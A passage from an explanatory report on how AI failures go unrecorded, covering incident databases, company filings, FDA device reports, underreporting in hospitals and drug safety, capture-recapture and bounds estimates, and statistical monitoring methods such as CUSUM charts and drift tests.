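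This difference arises partly because the repository collects harms and controversies, so a system that an organisation dropped for lack of data would rarely qualify. Outsiders also cannot easily see budgets or internal disputes. Stanford University withdrew its language model Alpaca after critics raised concerns about misinformation, but its spokesperson mentioned the cost of keeping the model online.

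The repository may still be right about deployed systems. Organisations abandoned 85% of its 91 systems after deploying them, whereas nearly all the abandoned systems in the survey ended during development. A team that is still collecting data is more likely to have trouble with data than with public protest. The survey is also very small, and Chappidi and Singh recruited volunteers through professional networks, mailing lists and workshops. It is good evidence that ordinary technical problems end some AI projects, but not good evidence of how often they do.

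### Campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues studied how public pressure leads organisations to abandon AI systems. Of the 40 systems in their sample, 24 had been abandoned in at least one place and 16 were still in use. The researchers built a timeline for each case from news articles, court documents and other public material, and identified six phases, which a campaign can repeat or skip.

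| Phase | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The public learns that a system exists or is harmful | Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing software for more than a year before a report revealed it |
| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence | In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and nurses estimated how a proposed home-care algorithm would affect 1,200 patients |
| Dissemination | Critics publicise the problem | The Associated Press reported on software that Oregon used to screen child welfare calls, and the state decided to drop it two weeks later |
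| Dialogue | The system's owner responds | An executive at an American eating disorder charity accused a critic of its chatbot of lying, then retracted the accusation |
| Decision | The owner or an authority repairs, keeps or abandons the system | A Dutch court ordered the government to stop using a system that predicted benefits fraud |
| Death | The owner phases out the system, and victims may seek redress | British exam boards withdrew grades set by an algorithm and used teachers' assessments |

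This method can only find systems that somebody has publicly opposed. Johnson and colleagues define abandonment as a decision to stop because of actual or potential harm, and they looked for cases where critics had demanded it. They then chose cases with enough public documentation to build a timeline. If nurses quietly stop using a poor prediction tool, they have no reason to campaign against it, and there may be no public record for researchers to find.

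Campaigns can also take a lot of time and money. Lawyers for people in Idaho who received home care through Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement over one algorithm. People with smaller losses or no lawyer might give up much earlier.

Johnson and colleagues chose the 40 cases for their variety and documentation, and stopped adding more when they found no new themes, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns. Even in these well-documented cases, relatively few owners publicly explained why they had abandoned a system. The researchers suspect that some had unstated reasons, such as pressure from shareholders.

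### Missing evidence of monitoring

Some researchers treat omissions from news reports as evidence about a company's conduct. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 AI Incident Database entries dated 2020 to 2026 to assess whether companies had met duties such as those in Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The paper found no evidence of such monitoring in 77.1% of the incidents and classified these as non-compliant.

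The percentage measures how often the database's reports mention monitoring. The researchers searched the reports automatically for relevant keywords and checked how each incident had come to light. Journalists writing about a wrongful arrest have little reason to describe the software company's monitoring plan, and may have no access to it. If every company in the sample had monitored its system, but reports mentioned this in only one case out of five, the study would still have found no evidence of monitoring in 80% of cases.

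The researchers treated similar gaps differently under European data protection law, classifying 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents as having too little evidence to judge. They acknowledge that missing documentation may reflect a limit of public reporting, but argue that it weakens public accountability either way. That is a reasonable point about what the public can see, and it doesn't depend on companies having broken the Act's rules. Many could not have done so, because the EU adopted the Act only in June 2024 and the sample starts four years earlier.

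Mumtaz and colleagues also found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). They rated 87.5% of those 24 as fully or partly compliant with the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders detected. The gap is partly a result of their method, because they used the way an incident came to light as one sign of whether monitoring existed. The 5% probably understates the share of all failures that internal monitoring detects, because a company that finds a fault and fixes it quietly is unlikely to appear in the database, as the researchers acknowledge.

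### Incidents that company filings leave out

Companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose important risks to investors in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These filings are a second public record, written by the companies, which can be liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused.

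One study combined records from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor into a set of 9,001 incidents, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filings from both before and after the incident. Language models classified each incident, and each passage about AI risk in the filings, as one of 24 types of risk. People who checked samples mostly agreed with the classifications.

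| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as security flaws and false information, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had covered the type of risk in the Gemini case but not the type in the search engine case.

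Even the covered half overstates disclosure, because a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate answers counts as disclosure for any incident of that type. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). An omission does not mean that a company broke the law, because the rules require companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an injury to one person may make no difference to the finances of a company as large as Alphabet.

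In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that companies never disclosed. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026 because companies added many AI risks to their filings after the release of ChatGPT. These broader warnings are not evidence that companies report more of their failures.

SEC filings cannot correct the databases' bias towards well-known companies. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. Three-quarters of the original 9,001 incidents involved no registered company, and the study could not include OpenAI, a private company linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The comparison also misses failures that never reached the news, because the study started from incidents in the databases and then looked for filings.

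### The FDA's medical device database

Medical devices have an older reporting system that does not depend on journalists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintains a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Importers and facilities such as hospitals must also report certain events, and individual doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

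*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices. It states that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. If so, at least 800 of the AI devices had no reports. The paper's table of product categories suggests less concentration, since the four largest categories contain 776 reports, or 82%. The two largest categories, with 63% of all reports, correspond to a laboratory microbe-identification system and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor.

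The number of reports is a poor guide to which devices are dangerous. Many of the DarioHealth reports describe mistakes by users, such as one who used expired test strips. Babic and colleagues note that the companies with the most reports may be the most careful about reporting. A system that sends patients' readings and alarms to doctors had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

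Important details are often missing. None of the 943 reports includes the event's location, 32% have no date, and 30% omit the reporter's occupation. Location is missing from about 90% of other device reports too, but it matters more for an AI system, which may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients.

Each report must classify an event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and these categories can also mislead. The two deaths in the database were both of people who used DarioHealth's monitor, but the written descriptions give no sign that the device caused either one. One "injury" involved a patient whose heart scan analysis had wrongly shown no problem, a mistake the manufacturer later traced to a human analyst, not the software.

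MAUDE has no category for drift or for poor performance in a particular group of patients. These faults rarely show up in a single case. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. None of the 70 healthy patients proves the device wrong, because it gave each of them a 20% chance of being healthy. Only someone who compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes can see the fault, so there is no individual event to report.

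Like the definitions of an incident, MAUDE also leaves out disuse, because an unhelpful tool is not normally a reportable malfunction. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance. These updates could reveal drift before an injury occurs, but only if manufacturers look for it.

Other countries' databases would be hard to use as a check on MAUDE. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulatory databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not mark which devices used AI, and several regulators did not let the public see their records of harmful events. The same product could also have different names in different countries. The FDA publishes a list of AI devices, but Ong and colleagues doubted whether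 some belonged on it.

### What the counts can support

One well-documented case proves that a type of failure can happen. The two reports of missing emergency alerts give any hospital with a similar system a reason to test its own alerts, even if nobody knows how common the fault is. Once an analyst removes duplicates and false reports, the number of remaining cases is also a minimum for the total number of failures.

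A rate requires much more information. The number of recorded failures in a year is roughly the product of three quantities:

recorded failures = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures recorded

A public database counts only reported failures, so its count can rise because people use AI more, because AI fails more often, or because the press takes more interest.

Driverless cars are one of the few cases where researchers can separate these explanations, because American companies must report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90%. They estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate based partly on announcements by the driverless taxi company Waymo, and one crash can produce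 several reports, but the error would have to be very large to reverse the result. A reader who saw only the crash totals would probably conclude that the cars had become more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a source that misses many failures can still be useful for comparisons over time, because the bias cancels out if it stays the same. If a database records 1% of failures in each of two years and failures double between them, its count will double too. A stable bias is more plausible for mandatory crash reports than for news, since press interest in AI has changed so much since the release of ChatGPT.

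Rankings are even less reliable, because the share of failures recorded can differ between companies as well as between years. Suppose two hospital tools each fail 100 times a year. One developer reports 60 failures and the other reports three, so a buyer comparing the records would choose the second tool and might get the less honest developer. An empty record may mean that a tool is safe, that hospitals hardly use it, or that nobody reported its failures.

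## Estimating how many failures are missing

Researchers need evidence beyond the public record to estimate how many failures it is missing. They can audit a random sample of cases, compare two overlapping lists, or work out the highest and lowest totals that fit the evidence. No published study appears to have estimated what share of AI incidents goes unrecorded. The best figures on underreporting come from hospitals and drug safety, where researchers have studied it for decades.

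### Auditing a random sample

An audit starts from cases instead of reports. Suppose a company's chatbot answers 200,000 customer questions a year. An auditor would take these steps (the numbers are invented):

1. Draw 1,000 answers at random.
2. Ask experts to check each answer without knowing whether anyone complained about it.
3. Count the wrong answers. The experts find 20.
4. Search the company's complaint records for those 20. The auditor finds 3.

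The estimated reporting rate is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. The estimated number of wrong answers in the whole year is 20 ÷ 1,000 × 200,000, or 4,000.

If a sample contains only 20 wrong answers, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Rare failures are even harder to study this way. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

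### Harm that hospital staff did not report

In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services describes its audit of 780 randomly sampled patients who left hospital in October 2008. All had Medicare, a public insurance programme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records, and doctors then examined 420 cases more closely. The doctors identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

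The office asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each event, and the hospitals answered for 293. Staff had reported 40 of those events, or 13.7% (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.4%). They had reported only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability.

The reporting rate varied much more with the type of event. Staff had reported all 5 falls that caused an injury, but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. Hospital managers thought staff probably had not considered 62% of all the events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. If staff had reported those as well, the rate would have been 38%.

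The 13.7% figure may be too low. Hospitals had to look for reports roughly two years after the events, and some may have held back documents because they feared lawsuits. The audit also counted some harm that nobody could have prevented.

HHS OIG later repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. According to its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, hospitals had failed to record 49% of the harm. HHS OIG regards the drop from 86% as a sign of improvement, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the later study also counted harm as recorded if it appeared in hospitals' other surveillance systems. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of 94 recorded events to outside authorities, and they reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

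Voluntary reporting did even worse in a study of three leading American hospitals. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm to 795 patients admitted in October 2004. In the Global Trigger Tool method, reviewers search a patient's record for clues, such as a prescription for an antidote, and investigate any they find. A doctor then confirms the result.

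| Method | Harmful events found | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Record review with the Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 90% |
| Automatic check of discharge codes | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% |

None of the eight events that ended in death came from a voluntary report. All three hospitals had extensive safety programmes, so a lack of reporting systems does not explain the result. The organisation that developed the Global Trigger Tool partly funded the study and had links to all of the researchers. But *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review that also found that voluntary reports identified only about 4% as many events as this kind of record review.

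All these rates depend on what reviewers count as harm. Classen and colleagues found harm in 33% of admissions, while older American studies with stricter definitions found it in about 3% to 4%. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) reports that results vary widely even among studies that use trigger tools. Reviewers also cannot find harm that nobody wrote down, so the true share of unreported harm may be higher than an audit suggests.

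### Unreported side effects of drugs

Doctors and patients in many countries can report suspected drug side effects to a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the side effects that researchers found through intensive data collection with those reported to a local, regional or national system.

The median rate of underreporting was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In the 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) describes underreporting as still a major limitation of voluntary reporting.

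When underreporting is this high, small errors in the rate have a large effect on the estimated total. An analyst with 100 reports would estimate about 560 side effects if 82% go unreported, but 5,000 if 98% do.

### Why these rates do not carry over to AI

Hospitals miss 86% of harm and drug regulators miss 94% of side effects, but it would be a mistake to apply these rates to AI by multiplying the number of recorded incidents by 7 or 17. The hospital rate measures how often staff failed to tell their own hospital about an event. For a failure to reach a public AI database, somebody outside the organisation must also learn of it and submit it.

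AI failures may also be harder to notice, report and confirm than drug side effects or hospital errors. A patient usually knows which drug they took, but may not know that software read their X-ray. All 189 hospitals that answered the 2012 survey had an incident reporting system, whereas a company that uses a hiring tool may have none. Reviewers could find unreported harm in detailed medical records, but a chatbot's logs might show a dangerous answer and not what the user did next.

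Reporting rates also depend on the type of event. In the same hospitals, the rate was 100% for falls and zero for fluid overload. The rates for fatal driverless car crashes and slightly unfair credit scores probably differ at least as much, so a single rate for all AI failures would be of little use.

The hospital studies are still a good reason to distrust a low count. They found that most harm went unreported even though hospitals had forms, trained staff and a legal duty to track it.

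### Comparing two overlapping lists

Ecologists developed a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 80 fish includes 20 marked ones. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the population, and the lake holds about 400.

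Researchers can treat two lists of failures as the two catches. They need the number of failures on the first list (a), the number on the second (b) and the number on both (m). If the second list contains the same share of the first list's failures as it does of all failures, then m ÷ a = b ÷ N, where N is the total. Rearranging gives:

N = (a × b) / m

The formula works only if the lists overlap. It would not work on the published totals of Classen and colleagues, for example, because their 393 events are the sum of the three methods' counts.

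Data on AI medical devices can illustrate the calculation. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched for each device in MAUDE, the FDA's flawed but public database of device problems, and in safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries.

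| | In European notices | Not in European notices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In MAUDE | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Not in MAUDE | 25 | 826 | 851 |
| Total | 41 | 862 | 903 |

The formula gives 52 × 41 / 16, or about 133 devices with a reportable problem. The two lists together contain 77, so about 56 would be missing. This estimate is only an illustration and does not appear in the paper, which used the data to study recalls. The paper's text gives 39 devices with European notices, but the categories in its table add up to 41. With 39, the estimate would be about 127.

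The 133 are devices, not failures, and one device may have failed thousands of times. Some of the problems, such as faulty labels or overheating, had nothing to do with AI. Even if the method's assumptions hold, a standard formula gives a wide 95% range, roughly 90 to 170 devices, because only 16 devices are on both lists.

### When the two-list estimate is wrong

The method assumes that being on one list makes a device neither more nor less likely to be on the other. A diligent manufacturer that reports to both lists increases the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. If the lists cover separate markets, the overlap can shrink and make the estimate too high. The table shows two invented cases, each with 200 faulty devices.

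| Invented case | On first list | On second list | On both | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each list has 60% of the devices from 100 diligent makers and 10% of the other 100 | 70 | 70 | 37 | 132 | 200 |
| Each list has 50% of the 100 devices sold mainly in its own market and 10% of the other 100 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 360 | 200 |

A device not sold in Europe cannot appear in a European notice. This alone would not distort the estimated total, because it would reduce the second list and the overlap in the same proportion. But devices sold only in the United States may have more American users, and therefore more reports in MAUDE, than devices sold in both places, in which case the estimate of 133 would be too high.

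Recalls help to show which error is more likely. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 21 of those were on at least one of the two lists. The total number of recalled devices is public, so it can serve as a test of the method:

- 14 recalled devices were in MAUDE
- 15 were in European notices
- 8 were in both

The formula gives 14 × 15 / 8, or about 26 recalled devices, when the real number was 43. Chance could explain part of the error because the numbers are small, but the error also suggests that problems recorded in one place are more likely to be recorded in the other. So the estimate of 133 is probably too low.

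The other 22 recalled devices were on neither list. If every recalled device had a reportable problem, at least 77 + 22 = 99 devices had one. Treating the recalls as a third list and comparing it with the 77 devices on the other two combined gives an estimate of 77 × 43 / 21, or about 158. This is also probably too low, because serious problems are more likely both to attract reports and to lead to a recall. Manufacturers had recalled half of the devices on both lists, but only 2.7% of those on neither.

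### Lists that share sources

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would be a poor pair of lists for this estimate. Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably draw on many of the same sources. A widely reported failure is likely to enter both, so the overlap would be large and the estimate too low. A failure that no journalist can discover has almost no chance of entering either, and the formula cannot correct for that.

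With more than two lists, statisticians can allow for some of this dependence. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) studied 1,562 deadly incidents recorded between 2014 and 2025 in an International Organization for Migration database. It sorted the sources for each incident into four groups: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Media reports often repeat government statements, so the model did not assume the groups were independent.

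Zens and Sigman estimated that between 2,170 and 2,952 deadly incidents had occurred and that the database contained 53% to 72% of them. Incidents with few victims were harder to notice and the most likely to be missing, so the database contained a larger share of the deaths, 62% to 81%.

An analyst could similarly sort the sources in an AI incident database into groups such as journalists, courts, regulators and researchers. The same difficulty would arise as in the migration data, where one team had collected all the reports. If the team found an incident through a UN agency, it might not have recorded a newspaper article about the same incident, so the lack of a newspaper source in the data does not prove that newspapers missed it.

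Estimating missing cases separately for each group can also correct a misleading comparison between groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examined cases of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded yearly rate was 0.57 per 100,000 for those who deployed and 0.38 for those who did not. After correction for missing cases, the rates were 0.76 and 0.44, so the gap was wider than recorded. Correcting for unreported failures could change a comparison between two AI developers in the same way.

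### Setting bounds

A researcher who cannot justify a single estimate can give a range instead. The economist Charles Manski developed methods for calculating such ranges when the reasons data are missing may be related to the quantity being estimated. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest that researchers could apply these methods to incident databases.

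Suppose a company checks 800 of an AI system's 1,000 decisions and finds 40 errors, a rate of 5%. It cannot check the other 200. The overall error rate is therefore between 4%, if none of those 200 decisions were wrong, and 24%, if all of them were. Assumptions about the unchecked decisions can narrow this range.

| Assumption about the 200 unchecked decisions | Errors among them | Overall error rate |
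|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 200 | 4% to 24% |
| They are wrong at least as often as the checked ones | 10 to 200 | 5% to 24% |
| They are wrong between one and three times as often | 10 to 30 | 5% to 7% |

The last range is narrow mostly because of the assumption that the unchecked decisions are at most three times as bad as the checked ones. The company would need evidence for that limit. If it lost contact with customers because the system had treated them badly, the limit could be far too low.

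The follow-up audit of American hospitals shows how bounds work with real data. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals gave information about 266 of 299 harmful events. They had not recorded 49% of the 266, and the auditors could not tell whether they had recorded another 16%, so between 49% and 65% of the 266 went unrecorded. Including the 33 events without an answer widens the range to about 44% to 69%.

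Bounds are less useful when a record contains almost no information about the cases outside it. At least 99 of the 903 AI devices seem to have had a reportable problem, but without further assumptions the number could be as high as 903. The capture-recapture estimate of 133 is much more precise only because it relies on the lists being independent, which the recalled devices give reason to doubt.

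### The closest studies of AI

Researchers who study AI incidents have mostly not measured what share of incidents goes unreported. Allmendinger and colleagues, for example, measured how often companies disclosed the risks behind incidents that were already known.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor. According to the paper, its totals count only reported incidents and probably underrepresent slow harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It also has no accounts from the children themselves. Combining three collections of public reports does little to fill these gaps.

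*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to AI agents with incomplete logs. It uses only synthetic data, which can test the method but cannot show how many actions go unrecorded in real use.

A deployer with good records could estimate how many failures of one system went unreported. University of Michigan researchers found that Epic's model had missed 1,709 sepsis cases, which was the harder part of such an audit. To finish it, the hospital would only have had to check how many of those cases staff had reported as failures of the model.

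## Statistical monitoring after deployment

A deployer can find silent failures by regularly checking a system's answers against ground truth, or by looking for indirect signs of trouble when ground truth is late or missing. Monitoring is easiest when the system has a defined task, such as scoring patients for risk, picking out urgent scans or reading an image, because an expert can usually tell whether an answer was right. It also helps attribute failures, because an expert who marks an answer wrong has already traced the error to the system.

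### The parts of a monitor

A monitor needs a log, a baseline, a statistic to compare with the baseline, an alarm threshold, and somebody who must act on an alarm. A laboratory at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses a neural network to look for leukaemia cells that remain in a patient's blood or bone marrow after treatment, and a technologist reviews every result. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory monitors the network.

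| Part | What the deployer must decide | The Mayo laboratory's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Log | What to keep | A drift score for each sample, and how the network's answers compare with the technologist's corrections |
| Baseline | What counts as normal | The data used to train the network |
| Statistic | What to calculate | How poorly the main patterns in the training data describe a new sample |
| Threshold | When to sound an alarm | A sample more than three standard deviations from the average gives an alert; five on one day, all in the same direction, count as drift |
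| Response | Who acts, and how | Laboratory staff look into alerts, and investigate fully if an audit finds more than one missed case |

Each shift also begins with a test file whose correct output the laboratory already knows, which shows whether the software is working properly.

In the first six months, 26 of 874 samples (3%) triggered an alert, but never five on one day. Most of the 26 contained far more cancer cells than the network's training samples usually did. The technologists' corrections revealed 13 cases that the network had missed, 12 of which differed from the typical form of the disease. The laboratory has not yet set a threshold for corrections, so a rise in them would lead to action only if somebody noticed it on the dashboard.

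Corrections cannot reveal a mistake that the technologist also missed, so every six months the laboratory has senior staff re-examine a random sample of 84 negative results. They found one missed case, the most the laboratory allows. Passing this audit gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of negative results are correct. With about 444 negative results in six months, up to 22 could still be wrong.

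### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a statistic over time and sounds an alarm when it crosses a limit. If a system's normal error rate is p₀ and experts check n random cases a week, a common upper limit is:

upper limit = p₀ + 3 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

For a normal error rate of 5% and 25 checks a week, the chart's limit is about 18%, so the alarm sounds at five or more errors in a week. If the true error rate rises to 8%, the chance of an alarm in any one week is only about 4.5%, and the first alarm takes 22 weeks on average. The chart is slow because it uses only the current week's errors.

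A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses from week to week:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of errors found in week t, and k is an allowance between the number expected normally (1.25) and the number expected after the decline (2). The best value of k in this example is about 1.6. The sum never goes below zero, so a long run of good weeks cannot offset the errors from a later decline. In these invented results, the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 5.5.

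| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 25 checks | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

The CUSUM chart gives an alarm in week 8, although no week has the five errors required for an alarm on the ordinary chart. With this threshold, a CUSUM chart would detect the rise to 8% in about 12 weeks on average, with roughly as few false alarms as the ordinary chart.

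Hospitals can adjust the expected number of errors for the difficulty of each case, so that a run of very sick patients does not make the model appear to be failing. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends risk-adjusted CUSUM charts and a related test that statisticians had applied in hindsight to two British scandals: the deaths of children after heart surgery in Bristol, and the murders of patients by the family doctor Harold Shipman.

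Both kinds of chart depend on ground truth and a sound baseline. If a system was already making too many mistakes when the deployer set the baseline, those mistakes look normal on the chart. A deployer who resets the baseline every month can miss a slow decline in performance. Ansari and colleagues found that when staff act on a correct warning, they can prevent the predicted event, which makes the warning look like an error.

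### How long an audit takes to find a decline

Before starting a random audit, a deployer can calculate how many checks it will need. The formula for a test of whether the error rate has risen from p₀ to p₁ is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

A z-value of 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and one of 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% takes about 380 checked cases, or about 15 weeks at 25 checks a week. If the system handles 1,000 cases a week, it makes 30 extra errors a week during that time, or about 460 in total.

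More checks shorten the delay in proportion. The last column assumes that each check takes an expert ten minutes.

| Checks per week | Weeks to detect the rise | Extra errors by then | Expert time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 460 | 4 hours |
| 50 | 8 | 230 | 8 hours |
| 100 | 4 | 115 | 17 hours |
| 250 | 1.5 | 46 | 42 hours |

Small declines can do more damage than large ones before anyone detects them. A rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% takes about 3,100 checks to detect. At 25 checks a week, that takes more than two years, during which the system makes about 1,250 extra errors. The time experts spend waiting for ground truth adds to these delays.

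*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, concludes that measuring errors directly gives the clearest evidence but suits periodic audits better than real-time monitoring, because it needs ground truth. Staff overrides can partly substitute for expert checks, although staff may override a correct answer.

Besides missing rare errors, a random audit includes few patients from small groups. If a group makes up 2% of patients, an audit of 380 cases will include about eight of them.

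### Checking doubtful cases first

Experts can find a decline in performance sooner if they concentrate on cases the system is likely to get wrong. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that models often perform worst where their predictions are most uncertain. It also cites methods for choosing which cases to check that keep statistical tests valid.

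Suppose a model marks 200 of its 1,000 weekly cases as doubtful. The table shows two ways its overall error rate could rise from 5% to 8%.

| Cases | Normal error rate | Decline mainly in doubtful cases | Decline only in confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 doubtful | 15% | 27% | 15% |
| 800 confident | 2.5% | 3.25% | 6.25% |
| All 1,000 | 5% | 8% | 8% |

If the decline is mainly in doubtful cases, experts who check only those need about 64 checks to detect it. At 25 checks a week, that takes less than three weeks, and by then the system has made fewer than 80 extra errors instead of 460. These experts will never detect a decline that occurs only in confident cases.

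Targeted checks also distort the estimated error rate. Experts who check only doubtful cases find errors in 27% of them, when the true rate for all cases is 8%. To correct this, the deployer must also check some cases where the system is confident, and weight each group's error rate by its share of all cases. Here 20% of cases are doubtful and the other 80% have an error rate of 3.25%, so the overall rate is 0.2 × 27% + 0.8 × 3.25% = 8%.

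The correction can make the estimate very unstable. If experts check 20 doubtful and 5 confident cases a week, each confident case they check represents 160 others, so one error among those five raises that week's estimate by 16 percentage points. A sensible compromise is to split the checks more evenly and combine several weeks of results before estimating the overall rate.

### Tests for input drift

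Tests for input drift need no ground truth, so a deployer can run them every day on every case. Many companies use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into groups and compares each group's present share (a) with its baseline share (b):

PSI = sum over all groups of (a − b) × ln(a / b)

Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients were over 65 when it set the baseline. If the share rises to 40%, the PSI for these two age groups is 0.04. If it rises to 55%, the PSI is 0.26, which exceeds the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

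Another common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as the share of patients below each age. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared these and three other methods in simulated 30-day periods, using income data. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm when nothing had changed.

| Cases per day | PSI | KS test |
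|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

PSI gave so many false alarms because 50 cases spread over ten groups leave only about five in each, and chance can easily double or halve such small counts. The KS test also detected up to 90% of the days on which Singh had artificially changed people's ages. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares all inputs at once, rarely gave a false alarm but detected almost none of the changes. These results come from one data set and changes to one input, so they are stronger evidence against using PSI on small samples than for using the KS test everywhere.

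False alarms become more likely as a monitor tests more inputs. If each of 22 independent inputs has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one that day is 68%. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect. Singh reports both effects, although the paper's detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without the correction.

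Tests of inputs can also miss a real decline in a model's performance. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a drift score calculated much like the Mayo laboratory's never triggered an alert while the model's precision fell.

### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

Many models attach a probability to each answer, and the average of these probabilities is a simple estimate of accuracy. If a model reads 1,000 scans with an average probability of 92%, about 920 of the readings should be correct. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the estimate is usually too high.

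Calibration reduces this error. In temperature scaling, a common method, the developer divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. For example, if there are two possible answers, a score that gives 95% confidence when T is 1 gives 81% when T is 2. The developer chooses the T that makes average confidence match accuracy on cases with known answers.

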